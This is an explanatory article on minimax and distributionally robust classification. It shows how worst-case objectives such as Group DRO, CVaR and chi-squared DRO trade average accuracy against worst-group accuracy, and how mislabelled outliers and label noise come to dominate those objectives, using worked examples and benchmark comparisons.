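# Worst-case robustness versus average accuracy in minimax classifiers

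## What does a minimax classifier optimise, and what does it give up?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by species or comments into toxic and harmless. A minimax classifier is the one whose largest expected loss over some set of cases is as small as possible. The cases may be the classes themselves, groups of people, reweighted versions of the data, or slightly altered copies of each input. Ordinary training instead aims for a low average loss, and the classifier that does best on average is rarely the one that does best in its worst case. Choosing the minimax classifier therefore usually lowers average accuracy over the population. Part of that drop can be a trade-off for better worst-case performance, but part can be waste that makes the worst case worse too, and average accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

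### Average loss and small groups

A loss function ℓ puts a number on each prediction, higher for worse. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. Training algorithms need something smoother and use stand-ins such as the cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as the model's probability for the true class approaches zero. The risk of a classifier with parameters θ is its expected loss over the distribution that produces the inputs x and the true labels y:

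R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Nobody has that distribution in hand. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, puts n labelled examples in its place and picks the θ with the lowest average loss on them:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Average accuracy gives each of the n examples a weight of 1/n, so a group counts in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 1% of the data can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier gets every member wrong.

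Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset around this weakness. Their Waterbirds images combine photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a good clue for most images but misleading for the rest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

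The same team used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the misleading clue. Blond men account for 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. ERM scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Two further datasets, CivilComments and COMPAS, recur in this literature. CivilComments holds online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of forming 16 groups from it by pairing each label with each of eight identities that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, black, white). In that paper's comparison, ERM has 92.1% average accuracy and 58.6% on the worst group. The gap can be wider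 still. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier for the same data was right on only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments in the "black" group. COMPAS is much smaller and consists of tabular records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained on 5,049 of its cases and checked four overlapping groups: White, Others, Male and Female.

### The game between learner and adversary

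Minimax training changes what the learner minimises. In place of one distribution there is an uncertainty set U of distributions, and the learner looks for the classifier with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe it as a game. An imagined adversary shifts the distribution within the limits of U to maximise the expected loss, and the learner picks the parameters that minimise that maximum. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, trace such formulations to von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding work on game theory in 1944.

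When the adversary's moves are reweightings of the training examples, the game becomes a simple training loop. The learner computes the current loss on each example, finds the weights that maximise the weighted loss, and takes a gradient step on that weighted loss. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) uses this procedure on larger datasets. A minimax learner is thus an ordinary learner with unusual weights, and what it gives up depends on those weights, which in turn depend on the adversary's options. Four versions of those options matter here.

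The oldest lets the adversary choose the class proportions. Write Rₖ(θ) for the expected loss on class k and πₖ for that class's share of the population. The learner then solves

minimise over θ: max over π of Σₖ πₖ Rₖ(θ)

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the adversary's best move is to put the whole population into the class with the highest loss. The objective is therefore the loss on that class.

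Group DRO applies the same reasoning to groups that someone has defined in advance:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g]

The groups may cut across the classes, as the bird-and-background combinations do. Training requires a group label on every example, but the finished classifier does not use one. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the adversary may pick any mixture of the groups, and the loss is again highest when all the weight is on one group.

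Often nobody has recorded the groups, or nobody knows which ones matter. The adversary can then reweight individual examples, under some limit on how far the weights may stray from equality. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the weight on any example to 1/α times its ordinary weight. The worst reweighting puts all the weight on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss over that fraction. For computation it has a convenient form, in which η is a threshold and only losses above it count:

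CVaR at level α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

χ²-DRO limits the total spread of the weights and puts no separate cap on each one. With w as the weight on an example relative to its ordinary weight, the adversary solves

max over w of E[w ℓ], where w ≥ 0, E[w] = 1 and ½ E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ

CVaR and χ²-DRO can weight the same losses differently. In a set of ten examples, eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3, so the average loss is 0.48. CVaR with α = 0.2 averages the worst two and gives 2.0. Each of those two gets a relative weight of 5, and the other eight get none. χ²-DRO with ρ = 2, which allows the same total spread in the weights, gives a worst case of 2.24. The example with loss 3 gets a weight of 6.7, the example with loss 1 gets 2.2, and each of the others gets 0.14. χ²-DRO therefore puts more weight than CVaR on the single largest loss,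 which is a problem if that example is mislabelled.

CVaR and χ²-DRO can replace Group DRO because they bound it from above. Zhai and colleagues prove that if α is the share of the smallest group, the worst-group risk is at most the CVaR, which in turn is at most the χ²-DRO risk for a large enough ρ. Lowering either one therefore protects every group of at least that size, even if the groups are unlabelled. Duchi and Namkoong give an example of this protection without group labels. The data come from several subpopulations with different centres, and the task is to choose one point that is close to the data in squared distance. With α = 1, the answer is the mean of the centres, weighted by how common each subpopulation is. As α shrinks towards zero, the answer moves to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all of them, regardless of the subpopulations' sizes.

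This generality lets the adversary assemble its worst fraction from any cases, including combinations that no real population would contain. Sagawa and colleagues prefer groups that reflect prior knowledge because a broad uncertainty set can lead to models that optimise for implausible distributions.

In adversarial training the weights stay equal and the inputs change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary add a perturbation δ to each input, within a set S of changes too small to matter to a person, such as a tiny shift in the value of every pixel:

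minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The classifier now takes the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of each input can cause, and minimises the average of these losses over all inputs. Common inputs still count for more than rare ones. Training this way also tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### A worked example with two classes

The loss of average accuracy from minimax training is easiest to see with ideal data. Suppose a classifier must use a single number x to decide between two classes. The common class makes up 90% of cases, and its x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The rare class makes up the other 10%, and its x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean +1 and the same variance. Both distributions are known exactly, and there are no outliers, wrong labels or shortage of examples.

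The sensible rules all have the same form: pick a cut, and assign x to the rare class if it lies above the cut. To minimise the average error, the cut belongs where the two classes are equally likely given x, which means

0.9 × exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = 0.1 × exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

Taking logarithms gives 2x = ln 9, so x = 1.10. This cut lies beyond the rare class's own mean, so the rule misses more than half of that class. The minimax rule must equalise the two error rates, because if one were higher, moving the cut slightly would reduce it. By symmetry, this puts the cut at 0.

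| Cut | Error on common class | Error on rare class | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (best average) | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.55 | 6.1% | 32.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 (minimax) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| −0.50 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 28.4% |

The minimax rule more than doubles the overall error. On average it does worse than a rule that always predicts "common", which is wrong 10% of the time. In a thousand cases, it correctly classifies 38 more members of the rare class but misclassifies 127 more members of the common class. Better training could not avoid this trade-off, because both distributions are known and each cut is already the best possible for its purpose.

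The trade-off is also very uneven. Moving the cut from 1.10 to 0.55 lowers the error on the rare class by 21 percentage points and raises the overall error by 1.7 points. Moving it from 0.55 to 0 lowers the rare-class error by another 17 points but raises the overall error by 7.2. Avoiding one more mistake on the rare class adds about one mistake on the common class when the cut is near 1.10, and nine when it is near 0. If the only aim is to minimise the total harm from errors, the cut at 0 is therefore right only if missing a rare case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true in screening for a dangerous disease. A designer who adopts the minimax rule without considering this ratio is in effect assuming that it is nine to one.

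### Moving along the frontier and falling inside it

Plot the error on the common class along one axis and the error on the rare class along the other. Each cut is a point, and as the cut slides from far right to far left the points trace a curve that bows towards the origin. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the curve is

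Φ⁻¹(1 − e₁) + Φ⁻¹(1 − e₂) = 2

No rule based on x alone can get closer to the origin than this curve, which is the problem's Pareto frontier. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) defines the frontier in general as the achievable sets of risks that no other achievable set dominates, where one set dominates another if it is no higher for any group and lower for at least one. Group DRO selects the point on the frontier where the highest group risk is smallest.

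*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) shows that, for convex losses and sufficiently flexible models, every classifier on the frontier minimises some weighted sum of the group risks. Changing the training weights therefore moves the classifier along the frontier. In the Gaussian example, weights of 90 to 10 put the cut at 1.10, weights of 75 to 25 put it at 0.55, and equal weights put it at 0.

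A classifier can also lie on the side of the frontier away from the origin. If the minimax rule decides a tenth of the cases by coin toss, its error rises from 15.9% to 19.3% on both classes, and neither class benefits. Noisy weights, a poorly chosen model or training on bad examples can unintentionally have the same effect. Martinez and colleagues use the term "unnecessary harm" for cases where another available classifier would be at least as good for every group and better for one.

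Their illustration uses two groups with different amounts of label noise, constructed so that no classifier on the frontier has equal risk for both. From the minimax point, the only way to close the remaining gap is to make predictions worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other. Minimax classification avoids this, and in this respect it is less wasteful than a rule that requires equal risk.

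The cut at −0.50, in the last row of the table, is on the frontier for the two class errors because the rare class has a lower error there than under any cut to its right. But the common class is now the worst class, with an error of 30.9%, and the overall error is 28.4%. Both average accuracy and worst-class accuracy are lower than at the cut at 0, so this cut is also wasteful by those two measures. Giving up average accuracy improves worst-class accuracy only as the cut moves from 1.10 down to 0, and a training method that puts too much weight on the rare class will move the cut past 0.

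Nobody can determine the true frontier from real data, so comparing classifiers can show that one is inside the frontier but not that one is on it. If classifier A has higher average accuracy and higher worst-group accuracy than classifier B, B is certainly inside the frontier. If each is better on one measure, both may lie on the frontier, or both may be well inside it. An observed trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the trade-off was necessary.

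There is some reason to suspect that it often was not. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the frontier shrinks to a single point that is best for every group at once if knowing the group doesn't help predict the label once the input is known, or if the group can be identified from the input. Waterbirds comes close to meeting the second condition because the background is visible in each picture, so an ideal classifier would face hardly any conflict between its groups. Conflicts that appear in practice must then come largely from limited models and limited data, such as the 56 images of waterbirds on land. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, the classes themselves overlap, and no amount of data will separate them.

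### The least favourable population

The statistical theory of minimax classification long predates neural networks, and it explains both why the minimax rule is robust and why it can be excessively cautious. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) presents the theory with a graph. The horizontal axis shows one class's share of the population, and the vertical axis shows the overall error. A fixed classifier has a fixed error rate on each class, so its overall error is a straight line. In the Gaussian example, the rule with a threshold of 1.10 has an error of 1.8% when the rare class is absent and 53.9% when every case belongs to it. The lowest achievable error at each share forms an arch beneath all such lines, and each line touches the arch only at the share for which its rule is optimal.

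The minimax rule is the line that touches the arch at its peak. The line is horizontal because the rule's error is the same whatever the mix of classes, and this is what makes the rule robust. It is also the best rule (the Bayes rule) for the population at the peak, which is called the least favourable population. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) and other papers therefore find the best classifier for each mix of classes, then search for the mix at which even the best classifier does worst. The two steps can be reversed without changing the answer if the risk is convex in the classifier's parameters and concave in the class proportions. For the two Gaussians, the least favourable population is half common and half rare cases, so ordinary training would produce exactly the minimax rule if rare cases were five times as frequent as they are.

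The worst-case population that a minimax classifier prepares for may never occur. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a direct-marketing campaign whose planners do not know how many people will buy. A strict minimax strategy can amount to planning for the worst case, in which no one does.

The remedy proposed by Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, is to narrow the adversary's options. An expert states a lower bound aₖ and an upper bound bₖ for the share of each class, and the adversary must respect them:

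minimise over θ: max over π of Σₖ πₖ Rₖ(θ), where aₖ ≤ πₖ ≤ bₖ for every class k

A doctor may not know how common a disease will be next year but still be confident that it will stay below some figure. In the Gaussian example, suppose the rare class will never exceed 25% of cases. The least favourable population within that limit has exactly 25%, and the best rule for it cuts at 0.55. This rule's overall error is 8.7% at the usual mix and 12.7% at the 25% mix. The ordinary rule, which cuts at 1.10, has an error of 14.8% at the 25% mix. The full minimax rule has an error of 15.9% at every mix, so it is worse than the ordinary rule throughout the permitted range and becomes better only once the rare class exceeds 27% of the population.

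Gilet and colleagues tested the method on records of 3,658 patients from the Framingham heart study, 15% of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Their algorithm starts from the class proportions in the training data, computes the best classifier for them, shifts the proportions towards the classes with higher error, and moves the result back inside the box whenever it falls outside. They widened the box from a single point, which gives ordinary training, until it included the least favourable population, which gives minimax training. As the box widened, the gap between the two classes' error rates narrowed and the classifier became better at identifying the patients who would fall ill, but the overall error at the worst proportions the box allowed rose towards its maximum.

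The method cannot determine the right box, and its guarantee holds only for class proportions inside the box chosen. If rare cases in the Gaussian example rose to half the population, the rule built for a limit of 25% would misclassify 19.3% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the full minimax rule.

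## Why do a few outliers dominate a worst-case objective?

An adversary that can change only the class proportions must reweight whole classes, so it cannot single out one bad example. CVaR and χ²-DRO let the adversary weight each example separately. It chooses these weights using only the examples' current losses, and a wrong label raises an example's loss just as belonging to a neglected minority does.

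### How CVaR sets its weights

Finding the worst weights directly means searching over as many numbers as there are examples. The threshold formula for CVaR, known as its dual, needs a search over only one number, the η that minimises η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)]. Raising η slightly adds to the first term and takes away from the second, in proportion to the share of losses above η. The two effects cancel when that share is exactly α. The best threshold is therefore the loss that a fraction α of the examples exceed. With η fixed there, the gradient that training follows is

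(1/α) E[ 1{ℓ > η} ∇ℓ ]

where 1{ℓ > η} equals 1 for losses above the threshold and 0 for the rest. At α = 0.05, each example counts either twenty times as much as in ordinary training or not at all.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) reaches the same pattern by considering how the adversary moves weight between examples. Suppose example i carries some weight while example j, with a higher loss, is still below its cap. Moving a small weight δ from i to j keeps the total unchanged and raises the objective by δ(ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ). The adversary can repeat such moves, regardless of why a loss is high, until the examples with the highest losses have all reached their caps, leaving at most one example, at the boundary, with a partial weight.

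### Twenty wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. A partly trained classifier has a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 on each of 930 ordinary examples, 1 on each of 50 examples from a minority, and 4 on each of 20 mislabelled examples. This means it gives the recorded label a probability of about 90%, 37% and 2% respectively. The mislabelled examples have the highest loss because the classifier is confident of the right answer and the recorded label is wrong.

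The minority makes up 5% of the data, so the guarantee for unlabelled groups requires α = 0.05. The worst 50 examples are then the 20 mislabelled ones and any 30 of the minority, whose losses are all equal. CVaR is (20 × 4 + 30 × 1)/50 = 2.2. The mislabelled examples are 2% of the data, but they get 40% of the weight and account for 80/110, or 73%, of the objective.

| α | Weight on ordinary examples | Weight on minority | Weight on mislabelled | Mislabelled share of objective |
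|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 93% | 5% | 2% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If a fraction ε of the data is mislabelled and has the highest losses, CVaR gives it a weight of ε/α, up to 1. Lowering α helps the minority until α reaches 0.07, the combined share of the minority and the mislabelled examples. Below that, lowering α further shifts weight from the minority to the mislabelled examples.

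The guarantee still holds at α = 0.05, since the minority's loss of 1 is below 2.2. But the learner can lower the 2.2 without reducing the minority's loss. Raising the probability of each false label from just 2% to 5% cuts the loss on the mislabelled examples from 4 to 3, which lowers the objective by 0.4. To get the same reduction from the minority, the classifier would have to raise the probability of the correct label from 37% to 72%, which turns wrong answers into right ones.

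The mislabelled examples' share of the objective overstates their influence on the parameters. With cross-entropy and two classes, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the classifier's score has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the recorded label, so it can never exceed 1. By that measure, the mislabelled examples supply 14% of the total gradient magnitude in ordinary training and 51% under CVaR. The problem also grows as training succeeds. If the classifier's loss on the minority falls to 0.1, the mislabelled examples still have 40% of the weight but make up 96% of the objective.

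χ²-DRO, without CVaR's cap, does worse here. With the same total spread of weights as CVaR at α = 0.05, which corresponds to ρ = 9.5, it puts 59% of the weight on the mislabelled examples and 34% on the minority. The guarantee that Zhai and colleagues prove for χ²-DRO uses a much larger radius, ½(1/α − 1)², or 180.5 in this case. At that radius the limit no longer restrains the adversary, and the 20 wrong labels take all the weight.

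### When only mistakes count

Accuracy corresponds to the 0–1 loss, which treats all mistakes alike and so leaves the adversary very little choice. Hu and colleagues work out the consequence for uncertainty sets that limit an f-divergence. The f-divergences, which include the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, measure how far the weights are from equal.

Their first theorem relies on averaging the adversary's weights. An f-divergence is convex in the weights, so replacing the weights on all the mistakes with their average keeps the adversary inside the uncertainty set and leaves the weighted error unchanged. The same is true of the weights on correct answers. The adversary therefore only has to choose one weight for mistakes and one for correct answers, and the worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its average error. It rises with the average error until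 it reaches 100%, where it stays. Below 100%, DRO ranks classifiers exactly as ERM does. The theorem holds for any model and any amount of data, provided the loss is 0–1 and the adversary can set the weights freely.

For CVaR, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the relationship explicitly:

worst-case error = min(1, average error/α)

At α = 0.05, an average error of 3% becomes a worst-case error of 60%, 4% becomes 80%, and 5% or more becomes 100%. For χ²-DRO, the worst-case error is e + √(2ρe(1 − e)), capped at 1, where e is the average error. In both cases, someone who tunes a classifier by its worst-case error over reweighted examples will end up with the one with the lowest average error.

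This ranking doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one group, which a worst-case measure should. Suppose two classifiers each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 examples. The first gets every member of a 50-person minority wrong, while the second has the same error rate in every group. At α = 0.1, both have a worst-case error of 50%, although the error on the minority is 100% for the first and 5% for the second. An adversary that could reweight only whole groups would distinguish them.

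*Boosted CVaR Classification* avoids this result by randomising. Take five classifiers, each right on 90% of the data, with at least four right on every example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR error of 100% at α = 0.1. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction keeps average accuracy at 90% but cuts the CVaR error to 20%, because no example has more than a one-in-five chance of a mistake. However, the same input may get different answers on different occasions. The argument also assumes that each input has only one correct label, which excludes the noisy data in which outliers cause harm.

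### A steeper loss

Training uses a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy, under which two mistakes can have very different losses, so the averaging step is no longer enough. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers an ideal case in which the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any function, f is differentiable, and the surrogate belongs to a class that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. These losses are classification-calibrated, which means that minimising their average with unlimited data and an unrestricted model gives the most accurate classifier. Under these conditions, the minimax classifier agrees with the most accurate classifier for the training distribution wherever the worst-case distribution has any mass, and at least one minimax solution agrees with it everywhere.

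The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the minimax classifier chose the less likely label for some input. It could do so only if the adversary had put extra weight on that label. But the other label would then have the higher loss, so the adversary could increase the total loss by moving some weight back to it, and the original weights were not the worst ones. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, χ²-DRO with an unrestricted model therefore has a solution that leaves the cut at 1.10, where ERM puts it. The adversary who controls only the class proportions moves the cut to 0.

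With finite data and a limited model, DRO does change the classifier, and the third theorem describes how. It applies to models with a single real-valued output, which covers two-class problems, and to any differentiable loss. The model may be linear or a deep network. Every stationary point of DRO (a setting of the parameters at which the gradient vanishes) is then also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, meaning one whose slope is

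slope of steeper loss = h(ℓ) × slope of ℓ

for some function h that is never negative, never decreases as ℓ grows, and is not constant. The adversary's weights supply h, since they rise with the loss.

The exponential loss, for instance, which corresponds to h(ℓ) = exp(ℓ), is steeper than the logistic loss. Suppose the classifier gets one example badly wrong, with a score of 4 on the wrong side of the boundary, and another slightly wrong, with a score of 0.5 on the wrong side. The gradient with respect to the score is 1.6 times as large for the first example as for the second under the logistic loss, and 33 times as large under the exponential loss. A minority example near the boundary, which a small correction would fix, therefore loses influence to an example that the classifier may never get right.

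Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still optimizes for the most accurate classifier on the training distribution, but with a loss that is more sensitive to outliers. This also requires the loss to be convex and h to be positive at the decision boundary. The KL divergence always meets the requirement on h, but CVaR may not, because its h is zero below the threshold. In the dataset with 20 wrong labels, the threshold is 1 and the cross-entropy at the boundary is ln 2, or 0.69. An example with a loss of 0.8 is therefore misclassified, but CVaR does nothing to correct it because its loss is below the threshold.

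In regression, the same loss often serves for both training and testing, so a steeper loss can provide real robustness to shifts as measured by that loss. In classification, the gain may exist only in the surrogate loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) still cites the collapse to ERM as a known property of DRO without structure on the weights. It also compares DRO with its opposite, which takes the best case over the uncertainty set instead of the worst. The best case suits data with correctable contamination, and the worst case suits shifts that may come after deployment. A high-loss example should therefore get more weight under the worst case and less under the best case, and the loss alone isn't enough to determine which applies.

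### Where DRO lost on both measures

Hu and colleagues compared ERM with unstructured DRO on eight datasets, using linear models with cross-entropy and averaging over 50 random train/test splits. Their adversary could reweight the examples by a KL divergence of up to 0.5. In the dataset with 20 wrong labels, an adversary with that limit would raise the mislabelled examples' share of the weight from 2% to 27%, but the minority's share only from 5% to 7%.

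They measured each classifier's ordinary test error and its error after the class proportions had shifted against it, again within a KL divergence of 0.5.

| Dataset | ERM, ordinary error | DRO, ordinary error | ERM, shifted error | DRO, shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 62.3% | 53.5% |
| adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| fourclass | 24.0% | 25.7% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
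| phishing | 6.1% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| 20newsgroups | 28.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 36.6% | 34.7% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 15.9% |

DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in every comparison. Its shifted error was lower on blood and letter, which looks like a trade-off, although on blood the shifted error varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points against 2.4 for ERM. On five of the other datasets, DRO was worse on both measures. It was also worse on both in four further comparisons, where the shift affected sub-categories within the classes. In one of these, on letter, the shifted error was 52.1% with ERM and 60.1% with DRO.

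When Hu and colleagues scored the classifiers by the surrogate loss instead of by mistakes, DRO had the lowest worst-case loss of the methods they compared, as intended. The improvement did not carry over to accuracy. They suggest sensitivity to outliers as a possible reason, but these comparisons do not separate the effect of outliers from the other effects of a steeper loss.

### Removing the outliers and putting some back

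Zhai and colleagues tested that explanation by modifying the data in the paper that introduced DORO, a version of DRO that discards the highest losses. They trained a small two-layer network on the COMPAS records with ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO. Both forms of DRO were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst-performing of the four demographic groups, and their test accuracy jumped up and down throughout training.

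The best versions of the three classifiers had fairly similar accuracy. ERM reached 69.3% on average and 68.8% on the worst group, CVaR 68.5% and 68.2%, and χ²-DRO 67.9% and 67.3%. But Zhai and colleagues used group labels on held-out data to select each classifier at its best point in training, and this selection hides most of the instability. On CelebA, they found that average accuracy over the course of training had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for ERM, 11.5 for CVaR and 8.9 for χ²-DRO. For worst-group accuracy, the standard deviations were 8.6, 21.5 and 19.1.

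On COMPAS, the DRO losses, unlike the accuracies, fell steadily on both training and test data. So the optimiser was working there too, and the problem was the objective it was minimising.

They first trained a network with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and retrained from scratch on the rest. Five rounds of this removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining 4,049, both forms of DRO became stable and did well. They then randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM did only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO became unstable again and lost much of their accuracy.

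ERM tolerates random label flips because they don't change which label is more likely. If the true probability of a label given the input is p, flipping 20% of labels changes it to 0.2 + 0.6p, which is above one half exactly when p is. Averaging over enough examples therefore recovers the more likely label. DRO disturbs this averaging because it gives extra weight to examples that disagree with the current prediction, many of which have flipped labels.

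The first step, deleting high-loss examples, can also remove rare and difficult cases with correct labels, which makes the data easier as well as cleaner. This is a particular concern for COMPAS, because a defendant who shows every sign of low risk and then reoffends is not an error in the records. ERM is 69% accurate on COMPAS, so it gets about three in ten cases wrong. Deleting a fifth of the training data could remove most of the cases that contradict the usual pattern without removing a single wrong label. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss some outliers and discard some good examples.

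Zhai (2025) raises this objection in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis that revisits the experiment and reports that DRO overtook ERM on the cleaned data. Zhai answers the objection with the label flips. Because the experimenters made the flipped labels wrong themselves, the flips show that wrong labels are enough to make DRO fail where it had just succeeded, but not that wrong labels caused the failure on the original data. Ambiguous but genuine cases could have had the same effect there. Deleting only the high-loss examples whose labels someone had checked and found wrong would separate the two explanations.

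A practitioner can safely ignore outliers that are errors, but if the outliers are people whose behaviour the available records cannot predict, ignoring them may mean ignoring a minority.

### Noise when the groups are known

Group DRO's adversary must give every member of a group the same weight, so it cannot single out the wrong labels. Whether this helps depends on which group the wrong labels fall in. If all 20 mislabelled examples in the earlier set of 1,000 are recorded in the majority group, that group's average loss rises to only 0.18, far below the minority's loss of 1. Group DRO then puts all its weight on the minority, which contains no mislabelled examples. If the same 20 are recorded in the minority group instead, they get 29% of the weight and make up 62% of the objective.

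Jo and colleagues tested Group DRO under harsher conditions in October 2026. They flipped each training label independently with a fixed probability, kept the validation and test labels clean, and measured accuracy on the worst group. They ran the same test on AFR (automatic feature reweighting), which does not need group labels for training. AFR first trains an ordinary network, then retrains its last layer with more weight on the examples where the first network did poorly.

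| Worst-group accuracy | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CivilComments, Group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| CivilComments, AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |

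A noise rate of 30% is extreme, but Group DRO already loses 18 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA at 10%. At 30%, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is lower than the 62.6% that ERM reaches without added noise.

Part of the reason may be how these benchmarks define a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the usual definition, in which a group is a pair of a label and a misleading attribute. If the groups come from the recorded labels, a wrong label also puts the example in the wrong group, and the smallest groups fill up with mislabeled examples from the largest.

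In the Waterbirds dataset, even a low rate of label noise can put many mislabeled examples in a small group. The training data contain 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If 1% of labels flip, about 35 landbirds on land are mislabeled as waterbirds and make up 39% of the recorded "waterbird on land" group. At 10%, about 350 mislabeled landbirds make up 87% of the group, and at 30% they make up 96%. On CelebA, a 10% flip rate would mean that 84% of the recorded "blond man" group are men who are not blond.

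Group DRO then gives too much weight to mislabeled examples. Suppose it weights the two recorded groups on land backgrounds equally at 30% noise. Nearly all the images in both groups show landbirds on land, but one group is labeled "landbird" and the other "waterbird". Training therefore pushes the classifier almost equally toward both labels for the same kind of picture, so worst-group accuracy should be close to 50%.

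Defining groups by the true labels would avoid the migration, but mislabeled examples could still get too much weight. If the 56 waterbirds on land get a quarter of the total weight, each counts 21 times as much as under ERM. At 30% noise, about 17 of them have the wrong label, and those get the same extra weight. With so few examples in the group, the errors have little chance to average out. When noise differs between groups, a group with inherently noisy labels keeps a high loss however well the classifier does, so the adversary keeps choosing it.

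The CVaR problem more directly affects methods that use a first model's mistakes to find minorities. JTT ("just train twice") trains one network, adds extra copies of the examples it got wrong to the dataset, and trains a second network on the result. In figures that Jo and colleagues take from earlier work, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 84.6% without added noise to 56.5% at 10% noise, 6.0% at 20% and 2.7% at 30%.

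A result so far below chance means that the second network has learned some answers backwards. This could happen if the first network judged only by the background. Without noise, its mistakes would be the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, which are exactly the examples JTT is meant to find. At 30% noise, its apparent mistakes would be about 168 of those birds and 1,366 mislabelled birds on their usual backgrounds. For a common kind of image, 70% of the labels are right and 30% are wrong, so if each apparent mistake appears three times in the new dataset, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones.

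AFR's steadiness on CivilComments fits the same explanation. Jo and colleagues note that, with noise, weighting high-loss examples heavily hurt performance on the clean validation data, so tuning chose nearly uniform weights. AFR also balances the two classes, which is most of what CivilComments requires, because toxic comments are the minority in every identity group. Balancing the classes does not identify the rare groups in Waterbirds and CelebA, because those groups lie within the classes.

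These tests may overstate the effect. They include no results for ERM on the noisy data, so part of the fall may be damage that any training method would suffer. The rival methods also kept the settings from their original papers, and stronger regularisation might have helped them. But good worst-group accuracy is still possible with noisy data. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, a method that Jo and colleagues propose gets 85.3% on the worst group. It weights examples by their similarity to a small set of clean, group-labelled examples instead of by their loss.

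## How is the trade-off measured, and how large is it?

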